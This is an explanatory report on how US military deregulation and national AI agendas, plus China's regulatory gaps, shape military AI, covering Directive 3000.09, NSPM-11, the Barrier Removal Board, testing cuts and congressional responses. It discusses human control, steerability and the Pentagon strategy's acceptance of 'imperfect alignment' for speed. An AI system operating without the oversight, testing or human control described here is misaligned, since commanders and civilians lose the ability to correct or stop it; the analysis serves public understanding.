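# How military deregulation and national agendas drive AI development in the United States and China

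## What are military deregulation and national AI agendas, and how can they steer AI development?

Governments influence the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through military deregulation and national AI agendas. Military deregulation means removing, waiving or weakening rules, reviews or contract limits that slow or restrict a military's development and use of AI. A national AI agenda is a government's stated goals for AI and the money, computing power, data and orders that back them. Both matter most in the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries and regard each other as military rivals. The central American body is the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its Chinese counterpart is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party.

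Military deregulation and national AI agendas often come together, though either can happen without the other. In January 2026 the Pentagon, writing as the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that promised heavy spending on computing power and created a board to waive internal requirements. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, industry in the mid-2010s began invoking a race with China, mainly to resist regulation. By 2025 the race had become a justification in Washington for direct investment, subsidies and export controls, a programme that began under President Biden and grew under President Trump. Such an agenda can also hurt the companies it favours. Limits on chip exports, for example, closed off a large market for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

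### Three meanings of deregulation

Writers say "deregulation" when a government has repealed a rule, exempted the military from a civilian rule, or never had a public rule.

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it rescinded and replaced NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* explains that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned a short list of uses, including some in the nuclear firing chain, and required extra oversight for a longer list of "high-impact" uses. A president can undo such a document with a signature because Congress never voted on it. The new memorandum may have kept some of the old restrictions, since the Council on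 Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says only that it revoked "certain restrictions".

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, exempts systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Recital 24* justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force.

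The Act's military exemption applies only to systems marketed or used exclusively for military purposes. A company that markets one image-recognition system to both armies and police forces must comply with the Act, but an army that buys an ordinary commercial system and uses it only for targeting is exempt. If the army later lends a purely military system to a disaster-relief agency, the Act applies to the new use. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for military purposes, but the legal text is broader because it also exempts civilian products used for military purposes.

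Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog expect the exemption to be hard to apply in borderline cases, because national security, which is exempt, is hard to distinguish from public security, which is not. The Atlantic Council calls such boundaries "porous" because AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and civilian rules shape the commercial products that armies later buy. The exemption did not loosen any earlier European limit on military AI, since the Act only created new civilian duties.

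The Pentagon had no directive on autonomy in weapons until the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) took effect on 21 November 2012. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Some companies now offer AI agents that draw up and test courses of action for commanders, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds it unclear where such software would fall. The uncertainty is far wider for China because the PLA publishes little about its internal rules, so the lack of a public rule does not prove that no rule exists.

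These differences affect what each kind of deregulation can explain. A repeal happens at a particular time, so it can help explain why developers build something this year that they did not build last year. An exemption can help explain why military and civilian AI diverge. The absence of a rule cannot by itself explain a change, because the rule was also absent before the change.

### Four channels of influence

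A state can steer AI development through what it buys (demand), the inputs it provides (supply), which systems it lets its military deploy and how quickly (permission), and what it lets suppliers forbid (contract terms).

Demand is the most familiar of these. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told its Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". A company that wants the contract now has a reason to design models that can be installed and updated quickly on military networks, work that ordinary customers may never ask for.

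Supply covers money, computing power, staff and data. Large AI companies can raise money elsewhere, but they cannot easily get military data. Researchers need pictures of camouflaged radars to train a model to recognise them, for example, so whoever holds the pictures can influence whether that research happens. The same strategy lists "combat-proven operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations" as an American advantage. It lets the Chief Digital and AI Office order the release of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses the office's own requests has seven days to justify the refusal.

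Directive 3000.09 sets the Department of Defense's rules for permitting autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by a human operator. Certain weapons of this kind must pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that lawyers have examined the weapon, and that test and evaluation is adequate to show whether the system works as intended and fails safely.

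The directive bans no weapons, but it makes some designs slower to approve than others. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, need no senior review, and neither do supervised systems that protect bases or crewed ships from incoming missiles. Developers who want quick approval therefore have a reason to keep a human selecting targets. In a possible example described by Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. Technical caution could explain that choice just as well as the review could. The government can also loosen this restriction without repealing the directive, because the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

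AI companies commonly attach usage policies to their products, and some of these policies forbid weapons work or surveillance. Contract terms determine whether those limits still apply after a sale. The January 2026 strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. This language prevents suppliers from forbidding any military use that the law allows. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns that the June memorandum also requires agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy.

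The clause did not cause every change in company policy. The AI Now Institute records that OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024 and that Google lifted its ban on weapons work in February 2025. Both changes came well before the order.

Contract terms also affect how much deregulation changes what the military can do with AI. If a supplier can forbid a use, its policy can block uses that the military's own rules allow. An any-lawful-use clause removes that limit, leaving only the law and the military's rules, so each later waiver or repeal has more effect.

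### Private competence and state control

Governments developed nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles in state programmes or through contractors whose only customer was the state. AI development began in a similar way, but industry later took the lead. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) traces the American case from the 1990s, when the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, still drove much of the work. Between 2004 and 2007, DARPA held three Grand Challenges, prize contests for driverless vehicles. The contests proved that vehicles could navigate difficult terrain on their own, and they helped to start a commercial industry. Within a few years, car makers and IT companies dominated the field. By 2023, industry was producing over 70 per cent of foundation models, the broadly trained systems that others adapt to particular tasks.

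The same holds for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time. Private companies build them and militaries adapt them, which limits what a state can steer. When the Pentagon installs a model that is already on public sale, the research behind that model is finished. Officials can still shape how the model is linked to classified data, integrated with weapons and command software, and tested. To influence the underlying research without funding it directly, they have to shape what companies expect the state to buy or permit next.

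Johansen and Kruck describe the resulting dilemma as a trade-off between competence and control. A state wants skilled private experts, but it also wants to prevent "shirking", when companies make too little effort, and "slippage", when they develop or use the technology in ways the state does not want, for instance by letting it reach a rival. Tight control takes away some of the independence and speed that made the experts worth hiring, while loose control leaves the state dependent on them. In their theory, which side the state favours depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the rivalry with other powers is.

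| Technological change | Rivalry between powers | Expected form of control | Period in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | State and companies pool their resources | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation: voluntary codes, little enforcement | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | The state builds up its own expertise | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation: binding rules and contract duties, with sanctions | Early 2020s |

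The paper measures rivalry partly by military budgets. US military spending was about thirteen times China's in the 1990s, seven times in 2010 and 3.7 times in 2015. The paper measures technological change by computing power and patents; the number of AI patents rose by 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022. It also finds that the form of control did not follow the party in power. Soft regulation lasted from George W. Bush's presidency into Barack Obama's first term, and the effort to build expertise inside the state began under Obama and peaked under Trump.

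The theory fits less neatly than the table suggests. Johansen and Kruck rate technological change in the late 2010s as moderate, largely because patent numbers levelled off, although researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They discuss Directive 3000.09 as part of the state's build-up of expertise in the later 2010s, but the Pentagon issued it in 2012, when their theory says soft regulation should have prevailed. They also study only one country and one field, autonomous weapons. They expect China to face the same trade-off despite the state's larger role in its economy, but leave that case to future research.

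Johansen and Kruck's scheme is still useful for understanding the American orders of 2026 because it concerns the state's control over its suppliers, not limits on the military itself. An any-lawful-use clause is deregulation for the military because it removes a supplier's restrictions. For the supplier, it is a binding duty backed by a penalty, which in their terms is hard regulation. A state can therefore loosen the rules for its armed forces while tightening those for the companies that equip them.

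### Turning points, 2012–2026

Most entries in the timeline are American because the US government publishes most of its orders, while much of China's policy has to be pieced together from procurement notices, military writing and law. The last entry is based on an internal Pentagon memo, which Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

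| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | The Pentagon issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. |
| 2017 | China publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. |
| 2018 | Google employees protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. |
| January 2023 | The Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09. |
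| October 2024 | Biden issues NSM-25 on AI in national security. |
| January 2025 | Trump repeals Biden's executive order on AI and makes "global AI dominance" the stated goal of US policy. |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon adopts its new AI strategy, including the any-lawful-use clause. |
| June 2026 | Trump replaces NSM-25 with NSPM-11, which also orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. |
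| Autumn 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposes an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo two months later sets deadlines for it. |

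## Which limits on military AI has the United States loosened since 2025?

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the main limits on the Pentagon's use of AI were its 2020 ethical principles, Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security (NSM-25), and Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Trump has since repealed Biden's memorandum. The principles and the directive remain in force, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has created a new way to waive the Pentagon's internal rules, and Trump has ordered him to update the directive. Congress has added reporting requirements and is considering firmer limits.

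### The rules in January 2025

The Department of Defense adopted its five ethical principles in February 2020, during Trump's first term, and reprinted them in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must answer for the AI they build and use, take steps to reduce unintended bias, and understand how their systems work. Each system needs well-defined uses and testing throughout its life, and people must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles carry no penalties, so they matter most where a more detailed rule refers to them, as Directive 3000.09 does when it requires reviewers to check an autonomous weapon's AI against them.

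NSM-25 covered the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Its accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, or to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They had to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

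Directive 3000.09 is narrower, since it covers only weapons, but far more detailed. How much scrutiny a weapon gets depends largely on who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular column of enemy tanks. A drone sent against that column is semi-autonomous even if it finds, tracks and homes in on the tanks by itself. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of a certain model within an area is autonomous. It remains autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop an attack, because it can still fire without anyone's approval.

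The exemptions from senior review cover supervised systems that defend drones, uncrewed vessels, bases, or crewed vehicles or ships. These systems may select only objects as targets, not people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt. An exempt weapon still needs a legal review and testing, and officials must record why it qualifies.

The written requirements are demanding for weapons that do need senior review. Reviewers must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or prompt the operator for further input. They must also check how the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, developers have to show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon that has already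 passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. However, "fielding" means operational use, so troops can try out a prototype in tests, exercises or experiments before the second review.

Any of the officials who conduct the senior review may ask the deputy secretary of defense for an urgent-need waiver. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver, but the waiver exempts the weapon only from the review. The directive's testing rules and its standard of human judgement still apply.

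The directive sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. It does not ban them or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on annual defence legislation, cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander who studies an area and decides to release a weapon there may satisfy the standard, even if the weapon then chooses its own targets.

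Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applied these rules before 2025. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. Without a public count of approvals, refusals and waivers, outsiders can observe a change in the directive's text much more easily than a change in practice.

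### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 gave officials new ways to set rules aside, though it repealed none of these documents by name. In it, Hegseth described military AI as a race and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The Barrier Removal Board is the provision with the widest reach. It meets monthly and may "waive non-statutory requirements", which are the Pentagon's own rules rather than acts of Congress. The Department of War put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of establishing the board. The under secretary is also one of the officials who review autonomous weapons before formal development.

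The senior review is a non-statutory requirement, so the board could have the power to waive it. However, the strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, which lets only the deputy secretary waive the review, and Hegseth did not explain how the two procedures relate. The board's power could be read broadly enough to also cover the directive's testing rules, which the deputy secretary's waiver leaves in place, or narrowly enough to cover only paperwork that delays software. Under the strategy, the board can grant waivers without an urgent need and does not have to publish them.

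Hegseth also listed the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. They include obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network, and "test and evaluation and certification". The order targets policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so it does not abolish testing. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to produce enough evidence to give confidence in a weapon, but under the strategy, a tester who asks for another month of trials may have to defend the delay.

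The same pressure comes from the rule that the newest commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release. Pentagon testers have less than a month with each new model unless the supplier gives them early access. That may be enough for a model that drafts reports, but the deadline is harder to meet if the model becomes part of a weapon, because Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after a software change to show that critical safety features still work. The strategy does not distinguish between these cases. It also tells the Chief Digital and AI Office to report every month on how quickly the Pentagon's leading AI projects deploy their systems. One of those projects, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

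Hegseth justified this haste by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system behave as its makers or users intend. On that reading, Hegseth was telling the Pentagon to accept AI that does not always do what its users want. But he did not define the word, and in a passage about learning speed and adoption rates, it could also mean agreement between offices. He gave no evidence about the size of either risk. The strategy also presents it as settled that rivalry with China justifies accepting imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, although this is disputed.

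The strategy redefines "responsible AI" in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include the any-lawful-use clause by early July 2026. He also barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to devise benchmarks for "model objectivity". The ban could conflict with the 2020 principle on bias, because developers also use tuning to reduce unintended bias. Whether it does will depend largely on how the benchmarks distinguish the two kinds of tuning. The office must also bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, so officials could rewrite the detailed guidance behind the ethical principles without repealing the principles.

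Hegseth defends the strategy by arguing that commercial AI models improve so quickly that a military using versions "months or years old" gives away an advantage. He also argues that the Pentagon learns more from putting systems in operators' hands than from central planning. Field trials do reveal problems that laboratories miss, but the strategy sets measures for speed, use and effect on missions and no comparable measure for errors or accidents.

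Basumallik and colleagues object that Hegseth seems to have "prized speed above all else". They contrast his strategy with the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress had passed a month earlier. The act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI systems, covering dangers such as poisoned training data and tampering by an adversary. The Pentagon must weigh how much the standards would reduce those risks against how much they would slow AI down. Basumallik and colleagues argue that Hegseth's memorandum suggests the Pentagon is likely to favour speed, so Congress may have to press for a rigorous analysis.

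### Memorandum 11

Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, went further than the strategy. It repealed NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework that listed the prohibited uses.

The new text replaces only some of the old prohibitions. It forbids the national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban mostly restates existing law, whereas Biden's framework named particular uses. The public text does not mention nuclear weapons or casualty estimates, although it lists precise operations that "minimize harm to civilians" as one purpose of military AI. A future official who wanted to hand part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine would no longer have to overturn the nuclear prohibition first, though its repeal does not authorise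 anyone to build such a system. The White House promised a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain limits that the public cannot see.

Trump justified the repeal by saying that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". In the memorandum, he also blamed them for making the military dependent on single suppliers, and asserted that rivals use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum does not identify a rule in NSM-25 that delayed a particular system, so readers cannot judge how much time the repeal will save.

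Small Wars Journal fairly describes the change in priorities as a move from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first", but Memorandum 11 also requires safeguards. Its policy has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and must test, evaluate, validate and verify it. The director of the National Security Agency and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for this testing. Agencies must also prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable, and the government is to set up a test range for AI in national security if Congress funds it.

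How much these demands restrict depends on their definitions. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". The Pentagon's 2020 principles are more specific, requiring the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues chosen goals. It improves safety by letting operators correct a system that pursues the wrong goal, but it also helps an agency override restrictions that a supplier has trained into a model. Neither the definition of controllability nor that of steerability requires a person to approve an attack.

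The provisions on suppliers strengthen the second interpretation. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, which is relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Trump administration reasons that soldiers need to be confident their tools will work in a war, whatever a supplier thinks of that war. However, a company that discovers a dangerous fault could not correct it without government approval if the correction materially changed the system.

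Critics focused on civil liberties and haste. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Memorandum 11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum's final section supports this objection somewhat because it denies anyone a right to enforce the memorandum in court. But that clause is standard in presidential orders, and under any president such internal rules depend on officials' willingness to apply them to themselves.

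Chinese observers noticed the mixture of loosening and control. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) points out that three days earlier Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Its title suggests that the June documents were more a move to bring AI companies into the security state than another round of deregulation. That is accurate for the companies, but within the armed forces the documents mainly removed Biden's restrictions and reopened the directive on autonomous weapons.

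### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update of Directive 3000.09. News coverage from September to early December does not mention a new version, and the 2023 text is still the latest public one. The Pentagon could have finished an update without announcing it. Congress should still know whether it did, because a 2024 defence law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

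Nobody outside the government can say what will change until a new text appears, because Memorandum 11 gives little direction. The update must support "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and be consistent with the memorandum's four pillars. Hegseth could meet those terms by abolishing the senior review, speeding it up, or keeping it and adding rules on newer kinds of AI. Crowell & Moring warned that the rewrite could "radically" change how the United States uses AI in warfare, but the memorandum does not require that.

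Memorandum 11 also orders an annual review of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Just over ten years passed between the first version and the second. A yearly review could keep the rules in step with the technology, but it would also give each administration a regular chance to relax them.

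Experts who favour updating the directive disagree about how much to change. CSIS argues that software now links sensors, decisions and weapons so closely that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would matter for Agent Network, a project in the January strategy that builds AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", because the present directive leaves the status of such software unclear. Just Security opposes an overhaul and prefers to tighten the existing definitions. A broader definition would bring more systems under review without making the review stricter, and a faster review of more systems could be a weaker check overall.

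Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the timetable a week after Trump signed the order. Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American troops, allies and partners. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing, or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that officials were hurrying to meet the deadline. The revision has apparently been delayed since then, which may mean that the Pentagon is taking more care than Gallego feared, or that officials disagree about the text.

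### Cuts to the test office

The testing rules also depend on an office that the Pentagon is shrinking. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the programmes that build them. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons and approves major programmes' operational test plans. It also evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard, including when an enemy tries to deceive or disrupt them.

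In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous staff. He said he did so because a review had found redundant work that no law required. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Congress decides the final amount.

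These cuts leave every testing rule in place, and the armed services carry out most tests themselves. But the Pentagon loses capacity to check those tests independently, at a time when the January strategy encourages programme managers to treat testing as an obstacle. Autonomous systems also need more of this work than older weapons, because the directive calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" and for new tests after software changes. With half the staff, the office can examine fewer programmes or examine each one less closely, and no public record shows which it has chosen for autonomous weapons.

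### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has so far mainly required the Pentagon to disclose what it is doing, through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The 2024 act required briefings on changes to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received a waiver.

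The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, shortened the delay. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. Unclassified notices are not always made public, so outsiders may still learn nothing about a waiver.

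Section 1061 makes it harder to use a waiver quietly, but it cannot stop one. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond the expected end date. They recommend requiring the Pentagon to report extensions and give regular updates on waivers without an end date. Section 1061's existing reporting duty appears to depend on what the Pentagon waives, not on who signs the waiver. If so, it would also cover a decision by the Barrier Removal Board to set the directive aside.

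The 2026 act also created statutory duties, which the board cannot waive. By June 2027, a Pentagon team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, while the January strategy expects new models to arrive within 30 days of release. The duty to assess covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users.

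The 2027 bill could turn some of the Pentagon's own rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed Memorandum 11. Liang reports that the draft largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the base text. The draft would write the directive's review process into law, along with detailed criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository.

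The committee's draft would also ban the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would restore part of what Trump repealed with NSM-25 and give it a stronger legal basis, since a president alone could not revoke it. The ban is narrower in one respect than Biden's framework, which protected the human role in actions critical to informing the president's decision and carrying it out. The Senate ban concerns the decision itself, and the committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. Even under the ban, an AI system could therefore help select targets or shape the warning that a president sees.

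The draft is open to autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It also includes the idea of "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, which came from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The phrase means that a person must answer for an attack, but like the directive, it does not require that person to approve each target.

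NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the Senate text for not explaining what human judgement would look like, while Liang describes the text's technical requirements as an attempt to elaborate on the standard. Both descriptions are accurate, because the text specifies what the machine must allow an operator to do, but not how much the operator must know or how much time they must have to think before an attack counts as a human judgement. Basumallik and colleagues see another uncertainty, because the draft does not address the directive's waiver. If Congress wrote the review into law without mentioning waivers, the deputy secretary might lose the power to grant them.

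The House took a lighter approach. Its draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and lists subjects the update must cover, including a procedure for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. The draft leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon, which would keep the rules flexible but also make them easy to change. A detailed statute could become outdated, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let strict provisions expire after one or two years unless it renews them.

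Neither version is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers published versions that day and that differences remained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, and on an alternative testing pathway for certain programmes. The nuclear-launch ban will take effect only if both chambers pass a version containing it and the president signs the bill.

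### Repealed, waivable and still in force

Since January 2025, the United States has loosened its limits on military AI mostly without formally repealing them. Most of the older limits still exist, but many are internal rules that the Pentagon can now rewrite or waive more easily. Only the statutory duties and the law of war are clearly outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

| Limit | Status in early December 2026 | What could change it |
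|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 and its prohibited uses | Repealed in June 2026 | A new presidential order or an act of Congress could restore them |
| Suppliers' own bans on lawful military uses | Ruled out in new Pentagon AI contracts by the January order | A new Pentagon policy or an act of Congress |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Waivable in cases of urgent military need, with notice to Congress | The update of Directive 3000.09 |
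| Other internal rules on testing, certification and network security | Waivable by the Barrier Removal Board | A decision by the defense secretary |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's testing rules | In force, though the board's power over them is unclear | The update of Directive 3000.09 |
| Ethical principles of 2020 | In force, but officials must align AI guidance with the January strategy | A decision by the defense secretary |
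| Duties to report waivers and to assess major AI systems | In force | An act of Congress |
| The law of war | In force | New treaties or changes in international law |
| Ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | Proposed by the Senate committee, not law | Passage of the 2027 defence bill with the ban included |

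## What limits does China place on its military's use of AI?

China regulates civilian AI in detail, but it has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for the PLA. The term "deregulation" fits Chinese policy poorly because the PLA could adopt, loosen or drop a rule without outsiders noticing, whereas observers can see when the United States repeals a published rule. Known limits include Party control of the armed forces, general rules on testing equipment, and treaty commitments. PLA researchers also publish doubts about AI, which are not binding but may affect what the military builds.

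Recent research supports the claim that no such public rule exists. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that the PLA had released no official guidance on intelligentized warfare, its term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. *Compliance by Design III* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, found that China publishes no detailed procedures for checking whether new weapons are lawful.

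China joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1983. Article 36 of the protocol requires China and other member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's public directive requires a legal review of autonomous weapons. Article 36 does not require states to publish their review procedures, so China does not breach the protocol just by keeping its procedures secret.

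### How the military falls outside civilian rules

China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists separate measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, research ethics and human-like AI services. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* reports that enforcement intensified in 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on ethics reviews on 3 April. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* records that the rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July.

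The 2023 interim measures on generative AI leave out most military uses. Article 2 applies them to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The measures therefore do not cover a PLA planning model or a model that a company builds only for the PLA. If the company also offers a chatbot to the public, the chatbot must comply. The draft rules on human-like services also applied mainly to public services and left out companies' internal use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

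This exemption covers a bank's internal model as well as an army's, because neither is offered to the public, whereas the European Union's exemption depends on a system's military purpose. The scope of the Chinese measures is therefore weak evidence of how much freedom Chinese leaders want the PLA to have.

Two laws mention the military directly. Article 54 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, leaves rules on protecting military data to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA. In DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the commission acts "according to provisions separate from this Law". Under the Chinese original and the English text in the Cyber Policy Portal, the commission writes separate measures "in accordance with this Law". The original therefore makes the law the basis for the military's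 rules, while DigiChina's wording suggests that the law does not apply to them. Neither version sets a deadline for the rules or requires the commission to publish them.

The Cybersecurity Law makes a similar division. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the version in force since January 2026, includes a new Article 20 that commits the state to improving AI ethics norms and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. Under Article 79, the Central Military Commission regulates the security of military networks separately.

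Both military provisions cover data and network protection. They do not address whether a weapon may choose its own targets or how much testing it needs, so even publishing the commission's data rules in full would not give China a public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Treating the military separately is common, and the Atlantic Council found that the broadest and strongest civilian AI frameworks exclude military uses. The United States differs from China mainly in that it publishes many of its military's rules.

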